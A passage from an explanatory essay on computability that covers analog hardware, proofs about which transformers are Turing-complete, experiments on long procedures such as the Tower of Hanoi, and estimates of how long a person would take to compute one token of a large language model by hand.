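Current chatbots run on digital chips, so the theorems about real weights don't apply to them. But engineers are also developing analog computers for AI, partly to save energy, and these machines represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analog machines compute exactly what Turing machines do, provided that "compute" means getting as close to the right value as required. It calls the apparent extra power of exact real weights "an artifact of unphysical idealizations". Several of the researchers work for anabrid, which makes analog computers, so they have no obvious reason to understate what the machines can do.

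Maass and Orponen's result allows only the power of a finite automaton because they assume a fixed amount of noise, which limits precision. The analog machines that match Turing machines can have as much precision as a calculation needs. Ulmann and colleagues explain that precision plays the same role in an analog machine as memory does in a Turing machine.

Analog hardware might still be faster or use less energy, which Ulmann and colleagues treat as a separate question from what it can compute. Similarly, quantum computers may solve some problems much faster, but they can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

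Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells with units that send brief pulses, or spikes. *SuperNeuroMAT* (2026) presents a simulator for networks of these units and cites a 2022 paper by Date and colleagues titled "Neuromorphic computing is Turing-complete". A system is Turing-complete if it can compute everything a Turing machine can, and it doesn't have to compute anything more. If a program on a digital computer can simulate a spiking network exactly, a Turing machine can too.

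If a manufacturer claimed that a chip could compute something no Turing machine can, no finite test could confirm it. Davis argues in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. Even if the chip correctly printed the first million digits of an uncomputable sequence, an ordinary program with those digits stored in it would print the same thing.

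## Which transformers are Turing-complete, and under what assumptions

The second step of the argument needs only an upper bound on what a transformer can compute, so it doesn't depend on whether a transformer can run every program. That question still matters because people often treat the phrase "transformers are Turing-complete" as a measure of how capable language models are. The proofs of Turing completeness concern idealised networks, and they differ in how long the network may run and which of its parts may grow with the problem.

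### A single forward pass

A transformer processes text in layers. For each position in the text, a layer uses *attention* to take a weighted average of the numbers at other positions, then does further arithmetic on the result. It processes all positions at the same time. A longer text means more work in each layer but not more layers, so a network with 80 layers does 80 rounds of work whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand.

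This makes a transformer resemble a circuit of fixed depth, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A circuit is made of gates, each of which turns some 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. Besides "and", "or" and "not" gates, theorists allow "majority" gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

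TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so every length needs its own circuit. The version of TC⁰ relevant here requires one simple program to generate all the circuits. Otherwise they could contain uncomputable answers, like the ones Siegelmann and Sontag encoded in a single weight.

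These circuits can easily compare the numbers of circles and crosses in a row, a task an unaided brain cannot do once the row is long enough. One majority gate checks whether more than half of the symbols are circles, and another checks whether more than half are crosses. If both output 0, the numbers are equal. The circuit's depth does not grow with the length of the row.

A forward pass stays within TC⁰ because a layer mostly multiplies numbers and adds up long lists of them. Majority gates can count many bits at once, so a circuit of constant depth can add up a long list, whereas adding one number at a time would take a deeper circuit for a longer list. If one layer takes a circuit of depth 30, 80 layers take depth 2,400, however long the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from this limit, which they had proved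 in earlier work. The proof allows each number's precision to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the text adds a fixed number of bits.

Some tasks seem to need more depth as they get longer. One example is a shell game with five cups, a ball under one of them, and a long list of swaps. A finite automaton can find the ball with just five states, one for each cup the ball could be under. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ circuits can't find it for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do so in a single forward pass. Nobody has proved this, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. The same conditional limit applies to deciding whether any route leads from one place to another in a town of one-way streets.

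### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that a model writes and reads back before it answers. In the shell game, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. It then needs only the last position and the next swap to compute the next position, and this computation takes very little depth.

How much this helps depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal measure that number against the length *n* of the input:

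| Intermediate tokens | Example for *n* = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log *n* | about 10 | at most what a Turing machine can solve with working memory proportional to log *n* |
| proportional to *n* | 1,000 | everything a finite automaton can solve, and more |
| up to any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | exactly the problems in P |

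P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. (It is unrelated to the set *P* of functions that a person could compute.) The shell-game and one-way-street problems are both in P.

The word "exactly" in the last row rests on two proofs. One shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine at a rate of one token per step. The other shows that a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that reads *n* tokens and writes *t* more in roughly *n*² + *t*² steps, because computing each new token involves all the earlier ones. The second proof also strengthens the second step of the argument, since it shows that a Turing machine can reproduce such a transformer's output without an exponential increase in work.

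P is a generous standard for what is practical, since it includes problems that take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for polynomially many forward passes is likely intractable. P is also far smaller than the class of all computable functions. To run every program, a transformer would need a chain of thought of unlimited length.

### How a list of tokens replaces a tape

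A Turing machine overwrites squares on its tape, but a language model only adds tokens to the end of a text. The simulation therefore records each step as a token that specifies what the machine wrote, which way it moved and which state it entered. The network reconstructs the current contents of the tape from these tokens.

A small machine shows how. It starts in state A on an empty tape and has five rules:

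| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 1 | right | B |
| B | blank | 1 | left | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 1 | 0 | left | A |
| A | 0 | 0 | stay | halt |

Call the first square 0 and the one to its right 1. The machine writes a 1 in both squares, goes back and changes both to 0, and then stops. A transformer that simulates it writes five tokens, each of which contains the last three entries in its row:

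| Token | Square | Symbol read | Written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | blank | 1 | +1 | B |
| 2 | 1 | blank | 1 | −1 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | B |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | halt |

To produce token 5, the network first adds up the moves so far: 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the machine is on square 0. It then looks for earlier tokens that the machine produced on the same square. The moves before token 1 add up to 0 because there are none, and the moves before token 3 are 1 − 1 = 0. The network takes the later of the two, token 3, which records that the machine wrote a 0. Token 4 gives the current state, A. The rule for A and 0 is to halt. If the network had picked token 1, it would have read a 1 and the machine would have moved right.

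Attention can do the adding and the looking up, but it takes averages, so at step *i* it yields the machine's position divided by *i*. Square 3 therefore appears as 0.3 at step 10 but 0.15 at step 20. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also computing 1/*i*, which is 0.1 at step 10 and 0.05 at step 20. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) have the same proportions, and transformers already contain an operation that rescales lists of numbers to a standard size. Rescaled to length 1, both pairs become (0.949, 0.316), so the network can match visits to square 3 at different steps.

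This method requires more precision for longer calculations. The rescaled pairs for squares 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about one part in a million, and the pairs for squares further out are closer still. With any fixed number of digits, the network will eventually confuse two neighbouring squares, so the proof uses more bits for each number as the calculation gets longer.

### One fixed model or a growing family

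Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that such proofs don't establish Turing completeness. A Turing machine handles inputs of every length with one finite table of rules. If longer problems require a transformer with a larger context window or more precise numbers, the proof is about a family of transformers, one for each size of problem. Cui and colleagues compare this family to circuits, each of which handles a single input length. A circuit isn't considered universal just because a bigger one exists for every longer input.

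Researchers who examined earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete found that most let the context window grow, the numerical precision grow, or both. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* does both, since its idealised transformer looks back at every earlier token and uses numbers of unlimited precision. A deployed language model has a fixed context window, precision and weights.

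Kolaitis and Sengupta, by contrast, don't count the length of the context window as a property of the transformer. They argue that a transformer can process inputs of any length, as a finite automaton can. They call this a useful abstraction and acknowledge that real windows are bounded.

People call a laptop Turing-complete despite its finite memory because they can add a disk without changing the processor. The same reasoning applies to a transformer if a longer calculation needs only a longer context window, which is like adding a disk. It doesn't apply if the calculation also needs more precise numbers or more layers, because those changes are like replacing the processor.

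### What happens when the window is full

A model with a fixed window can still process a long text if another program decides which tokens to show it at each step. Cui and colleagues call this program the context manager and prove that what the same model can compute depends heavily on which manager it is paired with.

One common method is to have the model write a short summary when the window is nearly full, replace the older text with it, and continue. Several coding assistants have a command for this. All the information the system keeps about what it has read must then fit in the window, and a window of fixed size can hold only a finite number of different texts. Cui and colleagues conclude that the system needs no more than constant memory, so it is a finite automaton. It can't determine whether the second half of an arbitrarily long text repeats the first half, or check the addition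 of arbitrarily long binary numbers.

Such a system may still have an enormous number of states, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will fail on any text people give it.

In another method, the model reads the tokens at the front of a long string and appends one token to the end, and the manager deletes the first token. The string works as a queue and serves as the memory, and its length stays equal to the input's. If the model always copies the first symbol, ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB, and the whole text passes through the window repeatedly. Cui and colleagues prove that a system of this kind can be as powerful as a Turing machine whose tape is limited to a fixed multiple of the input's length, but never more powerful. It can compare the two halves of a text or check a long sum.

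Even a window of two symbols is enough for this. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proves it by marking one symbol in the string as the square that the Turing machine is scanning. To move the mark left, the system moves it to the left-hand neighbour when the window shows that neighbour and the marked symbol together. Moving right is harder because the window never shows a symbol's left-hand neighbour when the system rewrites that symbol, so the mark has to be moved by a roundabout sequence of signals. For a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 steps and a move to the right takes 980,400.

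If every step deletes one symbol and adds one, the string can never get longer. Schuurmans and colleagues make the system Turing-complete by also letting the model add two symbols when the machine reaches the end of its tape, which gives the machine a new square. The model, its context window and its precision stay fixed, and only the string outside the model grows.

### A transformer with and without external memory

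*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers a single transformer with fixed precision that can read inputs of any length and write a chain of thought. It proves that this transformer can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, so it isn't Turing-complete.

In the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1, and so on, every further "+ 1" changes the answer, so the transformer has to distinguish every length. But as the input grows, attention spreads its weights over more tokens. If the network stores three digits after the decimal point and spreads its attention evenly over 3,000 tokens, each token gets a weight of about 0.0003, which rounds to 0. The numbers that encode each token's position also start to repeat when their precision is fixed. For long enough inputs, the network can no longer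 distinguish all the cases that need different answers.

Qiao and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited precision, changing any one token except the last in an input of *n* tokens changes the final numbers of a standard *L*-layer transformer by at most a constant times (ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*. For two layers, this limit falls by a factor of 500 when the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million. In arithmetic, changing one digit can change the whole answer, so the margin by which the network scores the right token above the wrong one must shrink towards zero as inputs get longer. Their theorem therefore rules out any transformer that does arithmetic of every length while keeping this margin above a fixed value. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision and no such requirement could be Turing-complete.

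The result changes when the transformer can write to an external memory. Qiao and colleagues define an agent as a loop in which one transformer decides what to do next, another does it, and simple tools copy the output into the memory. For any Turing machine, they construct an agent that simulates it one step per cycle. The transformers have fixed precision and only the memory grows, so adding the memory is like giving a person paper to write on.

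Cui and colleagues point out that a system whose context manager can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever the model is like. The tools in Qiao and colleagues' agent are much more limited, but even a simple tool in an endless loop can be powerful, since a single step of a universal machine is an easy calculation. The theorem is still not trivial, because the tools are the same for every Turing machine and the transformers have to supply the particular machine's rules.

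### Which parts have to grow

Since Merrill and Sabharwal's paper, several proofs have each removed one unrealistic assumption, usually by adding another. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), by Qian Li and Yuyi Wang, keeps the network's size and precision constant and lets only the context window grow. A transformer with a window of length *s* is as powerful as a Turing machine with a tape of length proportional to *s*. Lengthening the window is close to adding a disk to a laptop, but Cui and colleagues still count the construction as a family of transformers because no deployed model has an expandable window.

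The simulation is slow because it cycles through the whole tape at each machine step, which takes about *s* tokens. A run of a million steps on a thousand squares would need roughly a billion tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to about *s*ᶜ tokens per step, where *c* can be as small as one likes if the network has enough layers and attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer). For a million squares and *c* = 0.1, that is about 4 tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors, which the proof leaves out.

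Many proofs also assume *hard* attention, which gives weight only to the tokens with the highest score. Real transformers use *softmax* attention, which gives every token some weight. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, hard attention gives them weights of 1, 0 and 0, while softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Irrelevant tokens therefore always contribute a little, and these contributions can add up in a long text.

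*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can simulate every Turing machine. The proof covers arbitrary inputs only if the network has information about how far apart tokens are. Otherwise it covers only restricted inputs, such as strings of a single repeated letter. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) reports that the number of tokens in this simulation grows exponentially with the number of machine steps, and the precision grows in proportion to it.

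Brösamle and Eckstein instead use softmax attention with rounded numbers and let the network get bigger. Its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the time limit, so raising the limit from a million steps to a trillion only about doubles them. Their network writes tape positions as binary digits, which are easy to tell apart, and doesn't depend on tiny differences between averages. They calculate that a common 16-bit format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break the older constructions in short contexts even at 32 bits.

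| Proof | What grows with the problem | Tokens for *t* machine steps on *s* squares |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | window and precision | about *t* |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers* | window | about *t* × *s* |
| Li and Wang | window | about *t* × *s*ᶜ |
| Jiang and colleagues | window and precision | exponential in *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | window, layers and width; precision very slightly | about *t* |

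Brösamle and Eckstein also study models that summarise their chain of thought. If each summary contains the whole tape, the context window only needs to be about as long as the tape, however many steps the machine takes. This is consistent with Cui and colleagues' proof that a summarising system has constant memory when the model is fixed, because Brösamle and Eckstein use a larger model for a longer tape.

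### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All these proofs use hand-chosen weights. They show that some setting of the weights makes a transformer simulate a Turing machine, but not that training will find it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their upper limits apply to trained models, because the limits hold for any weights, but their positive results don't show that a model can learn to use its intermediate steps well.

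Qiao and colleagues prove a stronger negative result. If training is random enough to spread the final weights smoothly over a range of values, and the model must do arithmetic by one fixed step-by-step method, then the probability that training produces a transformer that correctly evaluates expressions of every length is zero. But a model would fail this test even if its first mistake came on an expression with a trillion symbols.

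To test how well their theory predicts what models learn, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by a standard search that tries a digit, continues until it reaches a contradiction, and then goes back. Models that kept the context short by summarising their work reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole chain of thought failed once it passed a certain length. Making these models larger helped, as the theory suggested. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although the older proofs suggest it should help.

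Schuurmans and colleagues tested Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, a model already in public use. They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a queue system with 2,027 rules. Each rule specifies which one or two symbols to add when the window contains a particular pair. They then wrote a single prompt that made the model apply all 2,027 rules correctly when it always chose the most likely token.

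Testing 2,027 cases is enough to cover calculations of any length, because each step depends only on the pair of symbols in the window. If the model responds correctly to every possible pair, and always gives the same response to the same pair, every step will be correct. The second condition is an idealisation, since the order of additions on a chip can vary between runs. The system also needs a simple outside program to hold the string and show the model the next pair.

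Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the same method works with a 4-gram model, which is just a table that predicts the next word from the previous three. A printed list of the 2,027 rules would work as well as Gemini. Since even a lookup table can be Turing-complete, we learn very little about how capable a language model is from a proof that it is Turing-complete.

### Following a long procedure

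Trained models often make mistakes on long procedures even when they have learned the rules. Small error rates add up, as they do for human clerks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9 percent this rises to about 693. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models, despite this tenfold difference.

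Qiao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. In one condition, the model had to answer in a single response but could write out its reasoning. In the other, it worked as an agent. The model chose the next operation, a tool fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and another tool put it back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no hints.

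On short expressions the agent was sometimes no better than a single response, or even worse, because every extra exchange was another chance to make a mistake. It did much better on long ones. With 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Overall, GLM4.5-air got 73 percent of the expressions right in a single response and 83 percent as an agent. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but 90 of the agent's runs failed because the output was cut off or in the wrong format. These were not leading models in 2026, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes in both conditions. The experiment mainly shows that it helps to store intermediate results reliably.

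The best-known dispute about long procedures is over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that the reasoning models of the time solved the puzzle with few disks but failed completely with more. Giving the models the algorithm barely helped, which suggested that they had trouble carrying out the procedure as well as finding it.

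Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution. When he asked for a program that would print the moves, models could write one. His objection to the grading is fair, but asking for a program changes the task, because the model has to know the procedure without having to carry it out. Other researchers repeated the experiment in smaller stages and still found failures on the Tower of Hanoi at moderate numbers of disks, so the output limit doesn't explain all the failures.

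In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how well models execute a long task that requires no planning or knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up at each turn, and asked them to keep a running total. Models that were perfect at a single turn got worse as the turns went on, although larger models stayed accurate for much longer. One cause was that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer didn't have this problem.

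Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported an error-free run of the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. With an error rate of one in a thousand per move, the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. To make the run reliable, they gave each move to a fresh call of the model, which, like Turing's forgetful clerk, received only the information needed for that move. They asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set margin, and they discarded answers that looked unreliable, such as those in the wrong format. The prompt already contained the strategy, so the model didn't have to discover it.

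## How long the calculation would take by hand

Nearly all the work of computing a forward pass by hand is multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results, so we can estimate how long it would take for any model whose size is public.

### One token of Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral announced its language model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. According to Mistral (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion weights but uses only 52 billion of them for each token. The weights form many groups, called experts, and the program chooses which groups to use for each token.

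To produce one token, each active weight needs about one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds for the multiplication and 10 for the addition, and works without breaks. At 30 seconds per weight, 52 billion active weights take 1.56 trillion seconds, or about 49,000 years.

Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) gave the number of active weights as 49 billion when the company announced the model, which would reduce the time to about 47,000 years. The 30 seconds is a guess, and changing it makes much more difference:

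| Assumption | Time for one token |
|---|---|
| 52 billion weights, 30 seconds each, no breaks | 49,000 years |
| 5 seconds each, with a good multiplication table | 8,200 years |
| 2 minutes each | 198,000 years |
| 30 seconds each, 40 hours a week | 208,000 years |
| a small model with 1 billion weights, 30 seconds each | 950 years |

Even the small model would take 158 years at 5 seconds per weight. If anything, these times are too short, because they leave out checking for mistakes and relating each token to the ones before it, which takes more work as the text gets longer.

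A 500-token answer from Mistral Large 4 would take about 25 million years to calculate by hand at the original rate. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so the same answer costs about a tenth of a cent to buy.

If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work, each would handle six or seven weights. They would finish a token in a little over three minutes if they could all work at once, but each layer of the network needs the results of the layer before it. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each layer has four rounds of multiplication, and each result is a sum of 8,192 products. People can do all the multiplications in a round at the same time, which takes 20 seconds. Adding 8,192 numbers in pairs then takes 13 steps of 10 seconds, since each step halves how many are left. A round therefore takes 150 seconds, and 320 rounds take more than 13 hours, even if passing the slips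 of paper around takes no time.

Adding more people wouldn't help, because each round has only about 160 million multiplications and most of humanity would have nothing to do. Each token also depends on the previous one, so a 500-token answer would take about nine months.

The weights must also be on paper. At 500 to a page, 1.05 trillion weights fill 2.1 billion pages. Printed on both sides, the stack would be about 105 kilometres high and weigh more than 5,000 tonnes. The clerks need all of it within reach, because different tokens use different experts. The rough work for a single token fills another billion pages, at 50 calculations to a page.

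### Why theorists treat the clerk and the computer as equals

The definition of computability includes no time limit, so whether a person *could* compute what Mistral Large 4 computes does not depend on whether the work takes a second or 49,000 years.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that whether a problem is computable is usually the wrong question, because almost every problem we want to solve is. For example, when he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. We can easily write a program that is certain to find the next prime after it, but nobody would say that we know that prime, since we have no method proven to find it in a reasonable time.

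Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems need, but it usually ignores constant factors. A method takes "on the order of *n*²" steps if, for large enough inputs, it takes at most *c* × *n*² steps, where *n* is the size of the input and *c* is some fixed number, however large.

If Mistral's computers produce 50 tokens a second, a person who needs 1.56 trillion seconds per token is about 78 trillion times slower. As long as this ratio is the same for short and long texts, it is part of the constant *c*, and the person and the computer are in the same class under the theory.

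Aaronson explains why theorists focus on whether the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the input size *n* or exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Small differences in speed depend on technology and on how we describe the machine, so a theory that tracked them would soon be out of date. A theory that distinguished only between finite and infinite numbers of steps would miss differences we care about. Aaronson compares exponential growth to reading every possible 400-page book instead of just one.

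He concedes that this classification can go wrong. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient, and one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient. But for an input of size 1,000, the first takes about one step, while the second takes a number of steps with 30,001 digits. He defends the classification by arguing that such cases rarely come up in practice.

A constant factor of 78 trillion is hardly a small difference in technology for the person holding the pencil. How much it is worth depends on the task:

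| Steps the method needs | How much larger a problem the computer can solve in the same time |
|---|---|
| *n* | 78 trillion times larger |
| *n*² | about 9 million times larger |
| 2ⁿ | only 46 items larger |

The computer's speed helps enormously when a good method exists, but hardly at all when the only method is to try every combination.

### The extended Church–Turing thesis and quantum computers

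The Church–Turing thesis puts no limit on how long a Turing machine may take. The *extended* Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine that can toss coins can simulate any realistic computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the device takes *t* steps, the Turing machine takes at most some fixed power of *t*, such as *t*² or *t*³.

A Turing machine is slower partly because it has to move along its tape one square at a time, while a computer chip can fetch any number from its memory fairly quickly. A clerk with a 105-kilometre stack of paper would similarly lose time getting to the right sheet.

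Quantum computers may be an exception to the extended thesis. They store information in qubits, and an exact description of *n* qubits can require 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty qubits can require about a thousand times as many numbers as Mistral Large 4 has weights, and each additional qubit doubles the total. Someone who simulated a quantum computer by writing down all these numbers would need exponentially more time as the number of qubits grew.

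There might be a faster way to simulate a quantum computer on an ordinary one. The best-known test case is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. According to Aaronson, the fastest known way to factor an *n*-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n* steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for quantum computers whose time grows only like a fixed power of *n*. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers have no equally fast method, so nobody has disproved the extended Church–Turing thesis.

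The original thesis holds either way because, as Aaronson notes, using a quantum computer changes the running time by at most an exponential factor. If a company someday ran a neural network on a quantum computer, a person could still work out the probability of each output by hand, but might be slower by more than a constant factor or a fixed power. Today's language models run on ordinary chips, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

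### Ten bits a second

Hand simulation is an odd way to measure how fast people are, since a typist can write a word in half a second without doing any of the network's arithmetic. A fair comparison would let people and machines each use their own methods.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, for example, types two words, or ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key because it doesn't affect the text.

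They find similar rates in activities that have little to do with fingers. In the memory sport Speed Cards, the 2018 record holder memorised a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so this is 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Other activities in their survey vary more than the headline number suggests:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
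| memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 5 |
| Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| professional StarCraft, a fast computer game | 10 |
| inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| reading English | 28–45 |
| speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| recognising objects | 30–50 |

Other researchers have mostly measured rates at the lower end. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the process that decides what we attend to, at 3 to 4 bits per second in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with a mouse averaged between about 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second. The difference between 4 and 40 bits per second matters little compared with the speed of a typical American home internet connection, which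 The New York Times (2024) puts at 262 million bits per second.

The main dispute is over what to count. In Case Western Reserve's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the findings on conscious tasks but says that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates such a rate by describing a person's posture as 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions. Updating this description ten times per second takes about 465 bits per second. The true figure for even this crude description is lower, because the joints don't move independently.

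Zheng and Meister's estimate for unconscious processing is about learning. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to the stripes, had taken in only about two bits of information about the directions of lines in the world. This calculation doesn't measure how much information a cat needs to keep its balance.

Boxuan Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) suggests why the measured rate is so low. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn only a few times per second. Each turn also requires precise control of many muscles, with constant corrections from touch and sight, but only the decision counts towards the rate. Language is similar, because a few words can bring to mind a great deal that speaker and listener already know.

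The rate therefore measures how quickly people make choices, but gives very little information about how good the choices are or how much work goes into them. Picking one of 32 legal moves in a chess position conveys at most 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion.

By the same measure, a language model that writes 50 tokens per second, at about four characters per token, produces 200 characters per second, or about 200 bits if we again count one bit per character. That is 20 times faster than the typist, compared with the factor of 78 trillion for hand simulation. The factor for hand simulation is so much larger because it uses the brain very inefficiently. *Artificial Stupidity* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second. If it comes anywhere near that, a clerk's brain performs more than a billion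 billion operations to multiply and add a few small numbers.

The 49,000 years therefore matter only for tasks where people have no good method of their own and would have to follow the language model's. People aren't necessarily slow at the other things a model does.

### Could people speed up?

Deutsch responds to the difference in speed by saying that people could use the same technology as machines to think faster. Elon Musk has a similar hope for his company Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He argues that people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer.

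Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead. They attribute the delay to thinking, which seems to handle one thing at a time, and say the fingers mostly keep up with it. People who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded, for example, take about as long to inspect the cube as to solve it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit, but added that nobody really knows why it exists.

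Jiang is more cautious. The measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies and equipment, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Implants may also help a great deal when someone's body is the obstacle. But a better connection to the brain doesn't by itself make the next thought arrive sooner, and Jiang expects the benefits to level off.

Deutsch could reply that these limits apply only to brains as they are now, and that future engineers might replace the slow parts. No law of physics obviously forbids this. People rebuilt this way might keep up with machines, but that would not make any present-day person faster.

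### The chess clock

In most serious chess games, each player has a limited amount of time and normally loses if it runs out. Suppose each side has 90 minutes for the whole game, and our clerk plays by working through the complete listing of a champion-level program that needs a billion multiplications and additions to choose a move. At 30 seconds per operation, the clerk could finish only 180 operations in 90 minutes and would need about 950 years to choose the first move.

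The clerk's move would be excellent, but the clerk would have lost the game on time more than nine centuries earlier. The rules of chess make the deadline part of the task. Steering a car and forecasting tomorrow's weather also have deadlines, after which the right answer is useless.

Let *N* be the set of functions that networks compute, and *P* the set that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute from written rules. For any deadline *d*, let *N*(*d*) be the functions that networks compute by that deadline, and *P*(*d*) those that a person working by hand computes by it. If *N* ⊆ *P*, then every function in *N*(*d*) is also in *P*(*d′*) for some later deadline *d′*. But it doesn't follow that *N*(*d*) ⊆ *P*(*d*), and the chess game is a counterexample.

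The clerk could ignore the listing and play normally. The result would then depend on how well people play chess under time pressure, which we can only find out by watching them play. Zheng and Meister point out that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and that a player who could follow many lines at once would have a powerful advantage.

### Speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is an exact simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. If it ran a million times faster than the original, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours.

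Such a system could run the same program as a person's brain, and so compute no function that a person couldn't, yet be far more capable in practice.

How much such a system could achieve is less certain, because faster thinking doesn't speed up everything. Suppose a research project takes ten years, six of them spent growing plants and waiting for measurements. Someone who did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. Fast thinking might lead to better and therefore fewer experiments, but the plants would take just as long to grow. Mathematics and programming involve much less waiting, so speed should help more there.

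### Hassabis and LeCun

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder, he gave chess as an example, saying that people are bad at it because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

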